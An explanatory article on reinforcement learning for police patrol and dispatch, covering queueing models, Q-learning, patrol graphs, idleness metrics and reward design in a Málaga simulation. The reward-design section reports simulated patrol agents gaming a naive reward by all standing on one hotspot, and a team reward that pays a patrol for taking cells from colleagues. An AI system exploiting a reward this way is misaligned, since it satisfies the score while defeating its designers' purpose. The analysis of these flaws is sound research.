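# Reinforcement learning for police patrol and dispatch: reward design, patrol routing on graphs and the risk of optimising for recorded crime

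## What are police patrol and dispatch, and what does reinforcement learning add?

Police patrol means keeping officers out in an area, by car or on foot, so that people see them and help is near when someone calls. Dispatch means choosing which patrol unit (a car or foot team) to send to an incident, and when. In most cities the same units patrol and respond to incidents. Researchers have used mathematics to plan this work since around 1970. More recently, some have turned to reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn a high score. The program might choose which street a unit drives down next, or which of four free units to send to a burglary. Almost all of these reinforcement learning experiments have taken place in simulated cities.

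### A shift, and how calls break it up

A police force usually divides its city into beats and assigns one patrol unit to each. Atlanta has six zones, each with several beats. A unit patrols its own beat but may have to answer a call elsewhere in the zone, as Repasky, Wang and Xie explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (2024).

Calls for service are requests for police that the emergency centre logs. Someone rings, a call-taker works out what is happening and gives the call a priority, and a dispatcher assigns it to a unit or holds it until one is free. The unit drives to the scene, deals with the matter, perhaps writes a report or takes someone to jail, and goes back on patrol.

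Police in Portland, Oregon, are dispatched to about 605 calls a day, or one every 2.4 minutes, according to the City of Portland's *Understanding Police Response Times and Staffing* (data as of July 2026). About 59 patrol officers are on the streets at any moment, including those already on a call. The average wait for a free officer is 10.9 minutes for a high-priority call and 87.4 minutes for a low-priority one. The drive then takes about the same time for both, at 8.6 and 7.8 minutes respectively.

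Response time is the sum of those two parts. Putting units in better places shortens the drive, but in Portland the drive is the smaller part even for urgent calls. Better positioning therefore can't do much for someone who has been waiting an hour and a half for a unit to come free.

Patrol has the same shortage. *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Solve Dynamic Bi-objective Police Patrol Dispatching and Rescheduling* (Joe, Lau and Pan, 2022) describes a shift as something like a university timetable, in which each unit has a list of areas to visit at set times and each area needs a minimum amount of patrol before the shift ends. If a unit in area 1 is sent to an incident in area 4, it spends one slot driving and another at the scene, and is then in the wrong place for its next visit. Either some area gets less than its minimum patrol, or another unit changes its plans to cover, which may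 disrupt that unit's timetable too.

Patrol and dispatch compete for the same officers' time. They can also require units to be in different places, since the best position for reaching the next call may not be one where a visible officer does any good. Sending a unit into another beat also leaves its own beat empty.

Real patrols depart from the timetable. Green and Kolesar (1989) report in *Testing the Validity of a Queueing Model of Police Patrol* that about 30 percent of calls in New York City drew more than one car, partly because officers heard the radio and sent themselves. Cars also went out of service for meals, petrol and repairs. One busy Brooklyn precinct had the equivalent of about six cars on duty by day and received 6.6 calls an hour, each taking an average of half an hour per car. Counting the second and third cars, that works out at roughly 70 percent of the cars' time spent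 on calls, which left the rest for patrol.

### Planning patrol before machine learning

The older methods come from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run services and organisations. Jan Chaiken and Richard Larson's 1972 survey, *Methods for Allocating Urban Emergency Units*, lists the decisions these methods help make: how many units to have on duty, where to put them, which area each should cover, when to move them, and how police cars should patrol between calls.

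The standard tool for deciding how many cars to deploy is a priority queue model. It assumes that calls arrive at random at some average rate, that urgent calls go ahead of the rest, and that each call keeps a car busy for a while. The average delay can then be calculated for any number of cars. New York's police used such a model to divide cars among precincts, but it badly underestimated delays. The replacement that Green and Kolesar tested accounts for calls that need two or three cars, where the first car is held until the others come free. It is useful for deciding whether a precinct needs five cars or six, but it doesn't cover where the free cars should drive.

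The obvious dispatch rule, sending the nearest free unit, isn't always best, even when the only goal is to reduce travel time. Chaiken (1971) proved this in *Allocation of Emergency Units*, and Carter, Chaiken and Ignall (1971), in *Response Areas for Two Emergency Units*, worked out where the boundary between two units' areas should go instead.

Larson and Amedeo Odoni's textbook *Urban Operations Research* (1981) includes the *Nonhomogeneous Rectangular City Example*. The city is two miles long with two units a mile apart, and half of all calls come from a narrow strip at the eastern end, next to unit 1. The nearest-unit rule puts the boundary between their areas halfway between the units, but the best boundary is about 0.08 miles closer to unit 1. Calls in that thin slice go to unit 2, although unit 1 is nearer, so that unit 1 stays free for the busy strip.

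Average travel distance falls by only 0.173 percent. The gap between the two units' workloads shrinks by about 16 percent, which is a more useful result. One small example can't show how much foresight would help in a real city, but it is a good reason to ask for numbers when somebody says that a far-sighted dispatcher must beat a simple one.

The calculations get harder with more than two units. Larson's 1974 hypercube model tracks which units are busy and which are idle, and uses this to calculate workloads and travel times for a whole district. Ten units already have 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, combinations of busy and idle. Gau and Larson (1988), in *Hypercube Model with Multiple-Unit Dispatches and Police Patrol-Initiated Activities*, extended the model to calls that need several units and to work that patrols start themselves. Xing, Zhu and Xie (2023), in *Generalized Hypercube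 Queueing Models with Overlapping Service Regions*, also count the calls waiting for each unit, because a unit recorded only as busy may have several more in its queue. They apply their model to Atlanta, where staff shortages have made it hard to keep one officer in every beat and units now cover overlapping areas. In one zone, better dispatch probabilities cut the imbalance in workload by about 20 percent without extra staff.

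A theorem in the same paper shows that fixed probabilities for who takes which call do as well as any rule that reacts to the current situation, if the only aim is to share out the work. To be worth using, a learned policy has to improve something else, such as response time.

Police must also decide where idle cars should wait. The p-median method chooses a given number of waiting places to minimise the average distance from a call to the nearest one. *Reducing police response times* (2024) compares several versions in simulation. Placing the cars once gave the lowest mean response time. Moving idle cars as others became busy covered the area better and still kept response times low.

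### Learning what a position is worth

In the two-unit city, a planner could calculate the value of keeping unit 1 free. A real city has dozens of units on the move and many kinds of calls, so nobody can write down a formula for that value. Reinforcement learning can estimate it from experience.

In a simple example, one patrol unit has two posts, a park and a railway station, three minutes' drive apart. Every ten minutes, the unit either stays where it is or drives to the other post. Each ten-minute period has a one-in-ten chance of a call, and two-thirds of calls come from the station. Callers at the unit's current post have no wait, while those at the other post wait three minutes. After a call, the unit returns to its post.

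The *state* is the information the decision depends on, which here is just the unit's post. The *actions* are to stay or to drive. The *reward* is the number the learner receives after each action. Here it is the negative of the caller's wait in minutes, with a further 0.15 subtracted whenever the unit changes post, to account for fuel and lost patrol time. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "drive if at the park and stay if at the station".

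On average, a spell at the station adds 0.1 minutes of waiting and a spell at the park adds 0.2. A unit at the park that considers only the next ten minutes should stay there, because driving to the station adds 0.15 minutes on top of the 0.1, for a total of 0.25. But the unit makes the drive only once, and each later spell at the station adds 0.1 minutes less waiting than one at the park. The learner accounts for this by adding up future rewards with a *discount*, a factor below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At a discount of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size.

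The *value function* gives the total discounted reward to expect from each state. At the station, where the best thing is to stay, that total is −0.1 divided by (1 − 0.9), or −1. A *Q-value* is the same kind of total for a state and a first action together, with the best choices from then on:

| Post | Stay | Drive to the other post |
|---|---|---|
| Park | −1.235 | −1.15 |
| Station | −1.00 | −1.385 |

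The best policy is to choose the action with the larger number in each row, so a unit at the park should drive. If the discount were below one third, the unit would stay at the park permanently. Wilson, Aydin and colleagues list too small a discount among their early mistakes in *Police Patrol Optimization With Geospatial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a slide deck from the mapping-software company Esri.

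I​t was possible to work out that table because the example came with its probabilities. *Q-learning* reaches the same numbers without them. The learner starts with a guess for every entry, say zero, tries an action, and moves the entry a little towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount and α is the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.1, the unit stays at the park, and a call comes from the station. The reward is −3, so the entry for staying at the park drops from 0 to −0.3. If the next spell is quiet, the entry rises to −0.27. After many thousands of spells, with ever smaller corrections, the entries settle near the values in the table. The learner must also try actions with low entries, because an entry that is too low would otherwise never be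 corrected.

A table works for two posts, but the number of states grows quickly in larger problems. Repasky and colleagues divide three Atlanta beats into 154 small places, which three units can occupy in more than 3.6 million ways, before counting which units are busy and which calls are waiting. They replace the table with a neural network, a *deep Q-network*, which estimates a Q-value for each action from a description of the state. The network can make reasonable guesses about situations that never came up in training, but without any guarantee that they are good.

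### Several units at once

A patrol unit on a street grid can move in up to four directions or stay where it is, so three units together have up to 125 joint moves, and ten have almost ten million. Dispatch also involves many combinations. If the dispatcher may hold units back and leave calls waiting, there are more than 234 million ways to pair ten free units with ten waiting calls. Learning a separate estimate for each joint action is therefore infeasible.

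One way to avoid this is to have each unit learn separately and treat the other units as part of its environment. Ten such *independent learners* need 50 estimates at each step instead of ten million. But because the other units are also learning, a move that was good last week may be bad now, and two units may both learn to cover the same busy corner. Independent learning doesn't guarantee cooperation, though it has worked in some cases.

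Units that do the same job can also share one network, so that each learns from the experience of all of them. Repasky and colleagues do this for patrol. Each unit gives the network a description of the city with its own position listed first, and all units receive the same reward. For dispatch, Repasky and colleagues use a separate optimiser that searches the possible pairings. In *Learning to Send Reinforcements*, Joe and Lau (2023) instead have units improve their plans in turn, each responding to the others' current plans, which avoids searching every combination.

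### Why the learning happens in a simulator

Q-learning needs a lot of experience. In the Atlanta experiment, each round of patrol training used 1.25 million simulated moves of about a minute each. That is more than two years of driving for one car, and there were 40 rounds. The simulated units moved at random while they gathered this experience, which police chiefs would be unlikely to allow on real streets. New York's commanders were very reluctant to let Green and Kolesar add or remove even one car for a test.

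A simulator for this purpose needs a map, travel times, a process that generates incidents, and the time each incident takes to resolve. Wilson and colleagues built theirs on the actual road network of a police district, with different speeds for siren on and siren off, and drew the length of each call from a curve fitted to past calls. Generating incidents was harder, and they tried three methods. Scattering incidents evenly avoids the bias of past records but puts crime in the wrong places. Following the historical density keeps the persistent hotspots but also, as they acknowledge in their slides, the historical bias. Having incidents attract and repel one another didn't reproduce the real hotspots. They also deleted some simulated crimes that fell close to a patrol, to represent deterrence, so a policy trained in this simulator will learn that patrols prevent crime because that assumption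 is built in.

Green and Kolesar considered simulating New York in detail but decided against it. They thought patrol was too loosely managed for anyone to write down rules a simulator could follow, and that the simulator would itself have needed testing against reality. Their objection did not depend on the computing power available in 1989, which has since increased greatly.

### Forecasting crime is a different task

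This differs from predictive policing, which usually means software that forecasts where crime will occur, such as the ten blocks likely to have the most burglaries next week. A patrol policy is a rule for what units should do. Two units with the same forecast shouldn't both drive to the top block, and the forecast alone doesn't determine which of them goes, by what route, or what happens when a call comes in on the way.

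Crime forecasting and patrol planning often appear together. Joe and colleagues note that much of the patrol literature begins by predicting hotspots from past data and then allocates police to them. *Cooperative Patrol Routing* (Palma-Borda, Guzmán and Belmonte, 2025) takes a map of past crime in Málaga as input and uses reinforcement learning to plan coordinated routes for a single shift. A system described as "only routing" can therefore still rely on forecasts, since the reward or the simulated incidents may include an expectation about where crime will be.

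The tasks also differ in how they can be tested. A forecast for this week can be compared with this week's records. But a new patrol policy would send officers to different places, and old records can't show what would have happened if officers had been there.

*Recorded crime* means the offences that appear in police data, not all the offences people commit. *Reported crime* is the part of it that a victim or witness brought to the police. *Discovered crime* is the part that police found themselves, usually because they were there, so the amount of it in any neighbourhood depends partly on where the patrols went.

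## How does a city become a graph, and how is a patrol route on it judged?

To plan a patrol, a program needs the city's streets represented as a graph, which is a set of places (nodes) and the links between them (edges). A patrol unit is always either at a node or travelling along an edge. At each node, it can stay or move to a neighbouring node.

### From streets to nodes

The most direct way to turn a city into a graph is to make every intersection a node and every street an edge. *Crime in Urban Areas* (2018) describes a patrol planner that does this and also weights each street by its importance. *Multi-officer Routing for Patrolling High Risk Areas* (2020) weights each edge by travel time, for cars averaging 50 km an hour. Officers spend some minutes at each node, and the route has to fit into their duty hours. Crime also happens between intersections, so a planner can instead make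 each stretch of road a node and link it to the stretches it meets.

Another way is to lay a grid over the map and treat each cell as a node. Roy and Srivastava (2021), in *Decentralized reinforcement learning for multi-agent patrol routing*, cut a police district into squares 100 metres across. Their model rules out only moves that leave the map, so a simulated car could drive through a lake. Palma-Borda and colleagues used 50-metre cells in Málaga, but deleted every cell without a road and linked neighbouring cells only where a road connects them. The resulting graphs had 921 to 1,766 nodes, with holes for the sea, the railway tracks and some hills.

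Hexagonal cells are a third option. All six neighbours of a hexagon are the same distance away, measured centre to centre, while a square's diagonal neighbours are 41 percent further away than the ones that share its sides. Hexagons don't follow the streets either, so they need the same check for roads.

Small cells locate crime more precisely than large ones, which combine several streets into one node, but they give the learner more nodes to handle. Cell size and step length together also set a unit's speed. In Málaga, a step lasts ten minutes, and a unit that never stops covers only 2.5 km in a shift. Palma-Borda and colleagues chose this slow pace because they think a patrol has to stay in a place for a while to be effective. But the pace also applies when a unit is only passing through, so an isolated hotspot one kilometre away takes 20 steps, or more than three hours, to reach. A policy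 trained on this graph will tend to leave such places out, although a real car could get there in a few minutes.

Repasky and colleagues based their Atlanta cells on recorded patrol car tracks, split into one-minute segments, which should keep simulated moves closer to real driving.

Alamdari, Fata and Smith (2012), in *Persistent Monitoring in Discrete Environments*, used a map of 12 places in central San Francisco as a test case, and others have since used it too. Every place has an edge to every other, labelled with the driving time, and the map isn't divided into cells. Driving between one pair of places takes nearly twice as long in one direction as in the other, which a grid of equal steps can't represent.

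### Measuring the wait

Researchers often judge a patrol by *idleness*, the time since a unit last visited a place. Robotics papers also call it latency. If the last visit to node v was at time h, the node's instantaneous idleness at time t is

L(v, t) = t − h

and it drops to zero at the next visit. *Average idleness* is the mean over all nodes and over the whole patrol. *Worst idleness* is the longest that any node waits at any time. The names aren't quite standard. Mallya, Sinha and Vachhani (2025), in *ε-Optimal Multi-Agent Patrol using Recurrent Strategy*, take the mean over the nodes at each moment and report the highest level it ever reaches, so their "average" figures come out higher than a true average over time.

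Some places matter more than others, so each node gets a weight, φ(v), which in police studies usually comes from crime counts. *Weighted latency* is the weight times the idleness, φ(v) × L(v, t). Ten minutes without a visit at a place of weight 2 count the same as twenty minutes at a place of weight 1. Many planners try to minimise the worst weighted latency, which is the largest value at any node and any time.

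Suppose one unit serves three loops of streets, A, B and C, which each take four steps and start and end at the same hub. If the unit takes them in rotation, it returns to each loop every 12 steps. If A has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, A's interval counts as 24. In the order A-B-A-C, the unit returns to A every 8 steps, which counts as 16, and to B and C every 16 steps.

| Order | A waits | B waits | C waits | Worst weighted latency | Average weighted idleness |
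|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| A-B-A-C | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

The worst weighted latency falls by a third, and no order can do better, because a unit that leaves A to cover another loop needs at least 8 steps to get round A again. But people on B and C now wait 16 steps instead of 12. The streets and the unit's speed haven't changed, so the change in waits comes from the weights. The average is 8 for both orders, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

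A very large weight on one place can hide long waits at others. If A's weight is 10, its 8-step wait counts as 80, and no order of visits can bring the worst figure below that. The unit could then go back and forth between A and B, visit C only once in 80 steps, and score the same as if it had visited B and C in turn. A worst-case score depends only on the largest weighted wait, so the other weighted waits can grow up to that limit without changing it.

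### Tours, partitions and reactive patrols

Yann Chevaleyre proved in 2004 that when one unit patrols equally important places, the best patrol is the shortest round trip through all of them, repeated for ever. Finding that trip is the travelling salesman problem, which is very hard to solve exactly on large maps, though good approximations exist. Several units can share the same round trip by spacing themselves evenly along it.

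When the weights differ, a single tour can be far worse than the best route. Alamdari and colleagues give an example with one important place in the middle, of weight 1, and minor places around it. The middle is one step from each minor place, and neighbouring minor places are two steps apart. With seven places, the tour takes 12 steps, so the wait between visits to the middle is 12 steps. Returning to the middle after every minor place cuts that wait to 2. The wait at each minor place is still 12 steps, but multiplied by a weight of one-seventh it comes to less than 2. With n places, the tour can be n − 1 times as bad as the best route.

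Alamdari and colleagues also proved that the length of the best repeating route can grow exponentially with the number of places, so no fast algorithm can always write it out. Their methods round the weights to powers of two and plan for places of similar weight in batches. One method guarantees a result within a factor of the best possible, and that factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of places.

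A partition gives each unit its own part of the map, as police beats do. *Minimizing Worst-Case Weighted Latency for Multi-Robot Persistent Monitoring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of when this helps. Three places form a triangle with sides of length 1, and a fourth lies at a distance of 5 from one of them. Three units spaced along a single tour would reach the far place every 4.3 time units. The best plan uses two beats, with one unit staying at the far place while the other two follow each other round the triangle, so that no place goes more than 1.5 time units without a visit. Splitting the triangle as well, with one unit parked at a corner and the other shuttling between the remaining two, raises the longest gap between visits to 2.

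Reactive patrols have no fixed route. Each unit goes to the neighbouring node with the longest idleness. This rule is simple and keeps working when a car drops out, but two units that reach a node together will choose the same next node and keep moving together. Mallya and colleagues simulated such a rule, with occasional random delays, on six real site layouts. On a city block with 87 nodes, their measure of average idleness was 949 seconds with five units and 1,119 seconds with ten. On a university campus with 116 nodes, it was 1,457 seconds with five units and 1,520 with ten. Doubling the number of units didn't shorten the waits in either case, probably because the units bunched together.

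In 2004, Santana and colleagues tried to train units to patrol better with Q-learning, in one of the first uses of reinforcement learning for patrol. In their first version, each unit chose its next move based on its current node, the edge it had arrived by, and which neighbouring nodes had the highest and lowest idleness. The second version also took into account which neighbouring nodes the other units were heading for. In both, the reward was the idleness of the node the unit had just reached.

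In the three-loop example, that reward has the same average per step for both visiting orders, and only the discount on future rewards separates them. In rotation, each visit earns 12 and takes four steps, which makes 3 per step. In the order A-B-A-C, the visits earn 8, 16, 8 and 16, which is also 3 per step. With A's weight of 2 included, both orders earn 4 per step. The averages match because the gaps between visits to a place always add up to the time that has passed, so frequent visits earn many small rewards and rare visits earn a few large ones. Wang and colleagues point out that rewards of this kind are not equivalent to worst-case latency, and that a learner can maximise them without finding the best patrol.

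### Repeating patrols come close to the best

Mallya and colleagues proved that a team of units loses almost nothing by repeating a cycle instead of following a patrol that never repeats. They start from any patrol, however irregular, and delay each departure so that it falls on a regular time grid, such as whole seconds. Every node's idleness at a departure is then a whole number of grid steps, up to some maximum, and the units can be in only finitely many positions. The number of possible situations is therefore finite, so one of them must eventually occur twice. The planner repeats the stretch between those two occurrences for ever, with units swapping roles between rounds if necessary.

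The repeating patrol's worst idleness is at most (1 + ε) times that of the original, where

ε = (1/w + 2/I) × D

Here w is the shortest travel time between two nodes, I is the shortest non-zero idleness at any arrival in the original patrol, and D is the spacing of the time grid. A fine enough grid brings ε arbitrarily close to zero, and the formula doesn't include the number of units. This bound also holds for weighted and average idleness. An earlier guarantee for cyclic patrols with k units allowed a result up to 2(1 − 1/k) times the best, or 1.8 times for ten units. On the city block with five units and a three-second grid, the repeating version scored 1,061 seconds against the original 949, well within the new bound of 1,510. The proof shows that a nearly optimal cycle exists, but planners still have to find it, and it may be very long.

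Wang and colleagues reached a similar result for worst weighted latency without first putting the movements on a time grid. They also showed that if units may wait only in multiples of some period Δ, the best achievable worst weighted latency rises by at most 2 × φmax × Δ, where φmax is the largest weight. For example, if the largest weight is 1 and units wait in multiples of half a minute, the increase is at most one minute.

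They then adapt the worst case for reinforcement learning. A learner adds up its rewards, and a maximum isn't a sum, so they include the worst weighted latency so far in the state and penalise the learner by that amount at every decision. Over a long patrol, the average penalty approaches the worst latency, and the policy with the lowest average penalty is the best patrol. They ignore an opening period to give units time to spread out from their starting positions.

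If a training run ends after a fixed number of decisions, a unit can do well by choosing many very short waits, because little time passes and no place goes unvisited for long. Wang and colleagues therefore end each run after a fixed amount of simulated time.

They tested the method against earlier ones on ten maps. On the San Francisco map, with three units, the best of the earlier learned methods was a deep Q-network by Jana, Vachhani and Sinha (2022), and the best hand-written rule was one for police patrols by Chen, Cheng and Wise (2017).

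| Method | Worst weighted latency | Average weighted idleness |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, after imitating a hand-written rule | 47.1 | 18.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, from scratch | 50.8 | 20.6 |
| Jana and colleagues | 87.1 | 20.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | 122.4 | 28.8 |
| Santana and colleagues, first version | 166.5 | 42.9 |
| Santana and colleagues, second version | 272.9 | 46.9 |
| Random movement | 405.7 | 55.6 |

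The new method leads by a wide margin in the first column, but it is the only one trained for exactly that measure. The 2022 network is close behind on average idleness. The theorem doesn't cover the trained policies, because training uses a neural network and a discounted version of the charge. Still, the method reached the best possible result on two small maps where that result is known. With a single unit in San Francisco, it scored 134, compared with the 202.3 that Alamdari and colleagues reported.

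### Patrols that are hard to predict

Roy and Srivastava say fixed patrol schedules suit policing badly, first because offenders can learn them by watching and time their crimes around them. Such schedules also don't adapt when the number of available units changes, and practitioners often find them wasteful.

One remedy is to have the unit choose its next node at random, with fixed probabilities for each move, which is called a Markov chain. The planner can set the probabilities so that each place gets a chosen share of the visits. In the San Francisco example in *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* (2020), that share is proportional to recorded crime, so the place with 133 of the 866 crimes gets, on average, 133 of every 866 visits.

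*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. For someone watching a single place, the outcome that matters is the gap until the next visit. If p(k) is the probability of a gap of k steps, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

A gap between visits to a place has an entropy of 0 if it is always 12 steps, and 1 bit if it is equally likely to be 8 or 16 steps. *Return-time entropy* is the average of this entropy over all places, weighted by their share of visits. *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of its measures of a patrol.

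The three loops, now with equal weights, show what unpredictability costs:

| How the unit chooses the next loop | Entropy of the gap (bits) | Average idleness (steps) | Longest wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| All three loops in each round, in a new random order | 2.2 | 6.9 | 20 |
| A fresh random draw every time | 2.8 | 10 | no limit |

All three patrols visit each loop equally often, but with fresh draws about one gap in eleven lasts longer than 24 steps. Reshuffling each round keeps most of the uncertainty of fresh draws with much less waiting. However, a patrol's predictability depends on what an observer can see. Under reshuffling, anyone who watches the hub and sees the unit finish A and B knows that C comes next.

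A little memory can make a random patrol more efficient. John and colleagues consider a corridor of four places and measure how many moves a unit needs on average to get from one place to another. Both places are drawn at random, weighted by how often the unit visits them. For a memoryless patrol, this average is the *Kemeny constant*. A memoryless unit may turn back in the middle of the corridor, and the best such patrol they found needs about 4.2 moves. A unit that remembers its direction and sweeps from end to end needs 2.6. In longer corridors, the memoryless patrol's average grows with the square of the length, while the sweep's grows only in proportion to the length. A pure sweep is predictable, but the unit can turn back now and then and still do at least as well as the memoryless patrol. An observer who assumes the unit has no memory will also underestimate how soon it returns.

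Entropy scores can be misleading too. Palma-Borda and colleagues calculated the entropy of routes over 100 runs and compared their learned policies with a simple rule that always moves to the highest-scoring neighbouring cell. From a fixed start, the rule scored 0 because it produces the same route every time. From random starts, with two units in one district, it scored 5.2, while the learned policies scored 4.8 to 4.9. The rule's extra entropy came entirely from the random starting points.

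### Why idleness suits robots better than police shifts

A robot that circles a building day and night passes the same few doors hundreds of times. Its starting point soon stops mattering, and the time between passes describes the patrol well.

An eight-hour shift in Málaga has 50 steps. Ten units can enter at most 510 different cells, counting the ones they start in, and even the smallest of the three districts has 921. More than 400 cells therefore go unvisited for the whole shift under any policy, so the worst idleness is always eight hours and can't be used to compare policies. Palma-Borda and colleagues call idleness "meaningless in our domain" and instead count how many of the highest-crime cells the units reach. They also don't want units to visit every cell, because some are of little interest or too far from the other hotspots.

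Idleness remains a reasonable measure for a short list of places that cars can reach several times in a shift, like the 12 in San Francisco. Even there, the theory fits police work imperfectly. Wang and colleagues leave out the opening period, which is a tiny part of an endless robot patrol but recurs at the start of every police shift. These guarantees also don't allow for calls, which would soon have pulled most units off a fixed cycle in the busy Brooklyn precinct that Green and Kolesar studied.

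## How are coverage rewards and revisit penalties designed, and how do they fail?

Unlike most games, a patrol has no built-in score, because nobody wins or loses a shift and a crime that a patrol prevents leaves no record. The designer has to invent a reward that rises when units cover the right places, and the learner will maximise that reward even where it departs from what the designer wanted. Palma-Borda and colleagues call designing the reward probably the main challenge of their work in Málaga. They tried two that failed before settling on one that mostly worked.

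### The Málaga experiment

Spain's National Police gave the researchers 376,737 crime reports from the city, covering 2010 to 2018. Officers had entered them by hand, with a street name for the location, and the researchers could map 304,125 of them (about four in five). They gave each 50-metre cell a value based on the crimes recorded there, counting all types of crime equally. These values form the target map, so it repeats any omissions or exaggerations in the records.

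The experiment covers three zones. Zone 3 includes the main railway station, a centre of theft and drug dealing, and has 1,999 recorded crimes per square kilometre per year. Zone 9 is a residential area near the city centre, with 1,672. Zone 10 is also residential and has many burglaries, but it is over 60 percent larger than the others and has 1,080 crimes per square kilometre.

Two, five or ten patrols work each zone on foot for a shift of 50 ten-minute steps. At every step, a patrol stays where it is or moves to one of up to eight neighbouring cells. No calls for service interrupt the shift.

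Each patrol knows where the others are, the value of nearby cells and how often patrols have visited those cells during the shift. "Nearby" means within one, three or six cells, depending on the experiment. A range of six cells covers a square 650 metres across.

The researchers trained the patrols with a version of *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which adjusts a policy directly, in small steps, towards actions that turned out better than expected. Each patrol estimates its own future reward, and another network combines these estimates into one for the team, which helps to identify whose moves contributed to the team's reward. Training ran for 100 million steps and took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card. Letting the patrols learn independently also worked, but took three times as long.

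### Two rewards that failed

Palma-Borda and colleagues first rewarded each patrol, at every step, with the value of the cell it was in. All the patrols went to one high-crime cell and stayed there.

The learner had found the best policy under this reward, which is to stand still. Suppose the best cell has a value of 100 and its neighbours have 60. A patrol that stands on the best cell earns 100 at every step, and a second patrol on the same cell earns another 100. A step spent anywhere else earns at most 60. More training would therefore only make the patrols stand still more reliably. Machine-learning researchers call it *specification gaming* when a policy scores well on the reward as written but misses its purpose.

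They then divided the cell's value by the number of visits it had received. A cell worth 100 gave 100 on the first visit, 50 on the second and 33 on the third. The patrols started to move, but they all went to the same group of neighbouring high-crime cells and stayed there. Isolated hotspots got no visits. Nothing discouraged the patrols from crossing cells outside the zone when that was the faster way to their target.

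Dividing a cell's reward by its number of visits doesn't necessarily stop patrols from crowding into high-value cells. Suppose four adjoining cells are worth 100 each, and an isolated cell worth 40 lies ten steps away across empty ground. A single patrol that circles the four cells for a whole shift still earns about 85 in its last ten steps. It would earn only 40 by walking to the isolated cell in that time.

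With five patrols on the same four cells, the visits add up faster and the rewards shrink. The last ten steps of any one patrol then add only about 16 to the team's total, so sending it to the isolated cell would be better. If all five stay anyway, it is because the learner hasn't found the better policy, not because the reward favours staying. This is easy to imagine, since a patrol that is still trying moves at random will seldom make ten right ones in a row towards a cell it can't see. Palma-Borda and colleagues don't distinguish between a reward that favours staying and a learner that hasn't found the better policy, although the two problems need different remedies.

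### The reward that replaced them

The final reward keeps the division by visits and adds a bonus for new cells, a penalty for unproductive ones, and a share in what the other patrols earn. Let v be the value of the cell and n the number of visits it has had from any patrol during the shift, including the current one. Inside the zone, in the version Palma-Borda and colleagues used for zones 3 and 9, a patrol earns

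r = v / (10n) + b − p

The bonus b applies only to the first visit to a cell. It is 50 if v is at least 10, and 5 otherwise. The penalty p is 12.5 if v / (10n) is below 1, and zero otherwise. A step outside the zone reduces the reward by 25. If two patrols enter a new cell together, the visit count goes from zero to two, so neither gets the bonus.

For a cell with a value of 40, the first visit earns 40/10 + 50 = 54. The second earns 40/20 = 2. By the fifth, the first term has dropped to 40/50 = 0.8, so the penalty applies and the patrol loses 11.7.

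The learner had difficulty training in zone 10, so the researchers doubled the bonuses there, to 100 and 10, and cut the penalties to 5 inside the zone and 10 outside it. The table gives the reward for cells of different values.

| Value of the cell | First visit | Second visit | Fifth visit | First visit in zone 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −7.0 | −12.3 | −12.4 | 5.5 |
| 9 | −6.6 | −12.1 | −12.3 | 5.9 |
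| 10 | 51.0 | −12.0 | −12.3 | 101.0 |
| 40 | 54.0 | 2.0 | −11.7 | 104.0 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 110.0 |

Most of the reward comes from the bonus. Raising a cell's value from 9 to 10 changes the reward from −6.6 to 51, while raising it from 10 to 100 adds only another 9. A patrol therefore earns the most by entering as many new cells above the threshold as it can, which is quite different from watching the places with the most crime, because how far a cell is above the threshold makes little difference.

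The number of cells that pass the threshold depends on the units. Palma-Borda and colleagues refer to the value both as a number of crimes and as a crime rate. Zone 3 averages five recorded crimes per cell per year, or 45 over the nine years of data. To earn the large bonus, a cell needs twice the average if the values are yearly, but less than a quarter of the average if they are nine-year totals.

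The zone 10 settings also change what the patrol is rewarded for. In zones 3 and 9, a first visit to a cell with no recorded crime carries a penalty of 7.5, so patrols have a reason to avoid such cells unless they lead to higher rewards. In zone 10, the same visit earns a reward of 5. The researchers made the change to help training, and it removes the first-visit penalty for crossing these cells to reach an isolated hotspot, but it also rewards patrols for entering them when they don't lead to one.

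In Palma-Borda and colleagues' model, a cell's value falls with each visit and resets only at the end of the shift. Four visits in the first hour use up a cell worth 40, and any patrol that returns after that incurs a penalty of at least 11.7, even seven hours later. The researchers base the falling value on evidence suggesting that too much patrolling in one area makes patrols less effective for a short time, but in the model the effect lasts for the rest of the shift. They plan to let values recover within a shift in later work.

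Finally, the team reward gives each patrol its own r plus the sum of every patrol's r, so its own r counts twice. This is meant to prevent "lazy" patrols, which do nothing useful but still receive reward from what the others do. If ten patrols have equal r, a patrol's own r makes up two-elevenths of its reward, compared with one-tenth under a simple sum.

But double counting also rewards a patrol for taking a new cell that a colleague was about to enter. The patrol gains 54 and the colleague loses 54, so the team's total stays the same, but the patrol's own reward rises by 2 × 54 − 54 = 54. Its reward can rise even when the move makes the team worse off, as long as the patrol gains more than half of what the others lose. Sharing one network among all the patrols may reduce this effect, but the researchers don't report whether it happened.

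### How much of the high-crime area did they cover?

Palma-Borda and colleagues warn that a flawed set-up can lead a learner to collect reward in unintended ways, which the reward alone won't reveal. They therefore judge the trained patrols by a separate measure, the *coverage index*. They rank the cells in a zone by recorded crime, take the top 3, 5, 10 or 20 percent, and calculate the share of these that at least one patrol enters during the shift. In zone 3, the top 3 percent is about 20 cells.

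A separate measure is useful because it would expose patrols that all stand on one hotspot. But it isn't independent of the reward, because it ranks cells by the same crime counts. A high score means that training sent patrols to places with many past reports, not that they would be near the next crimes.

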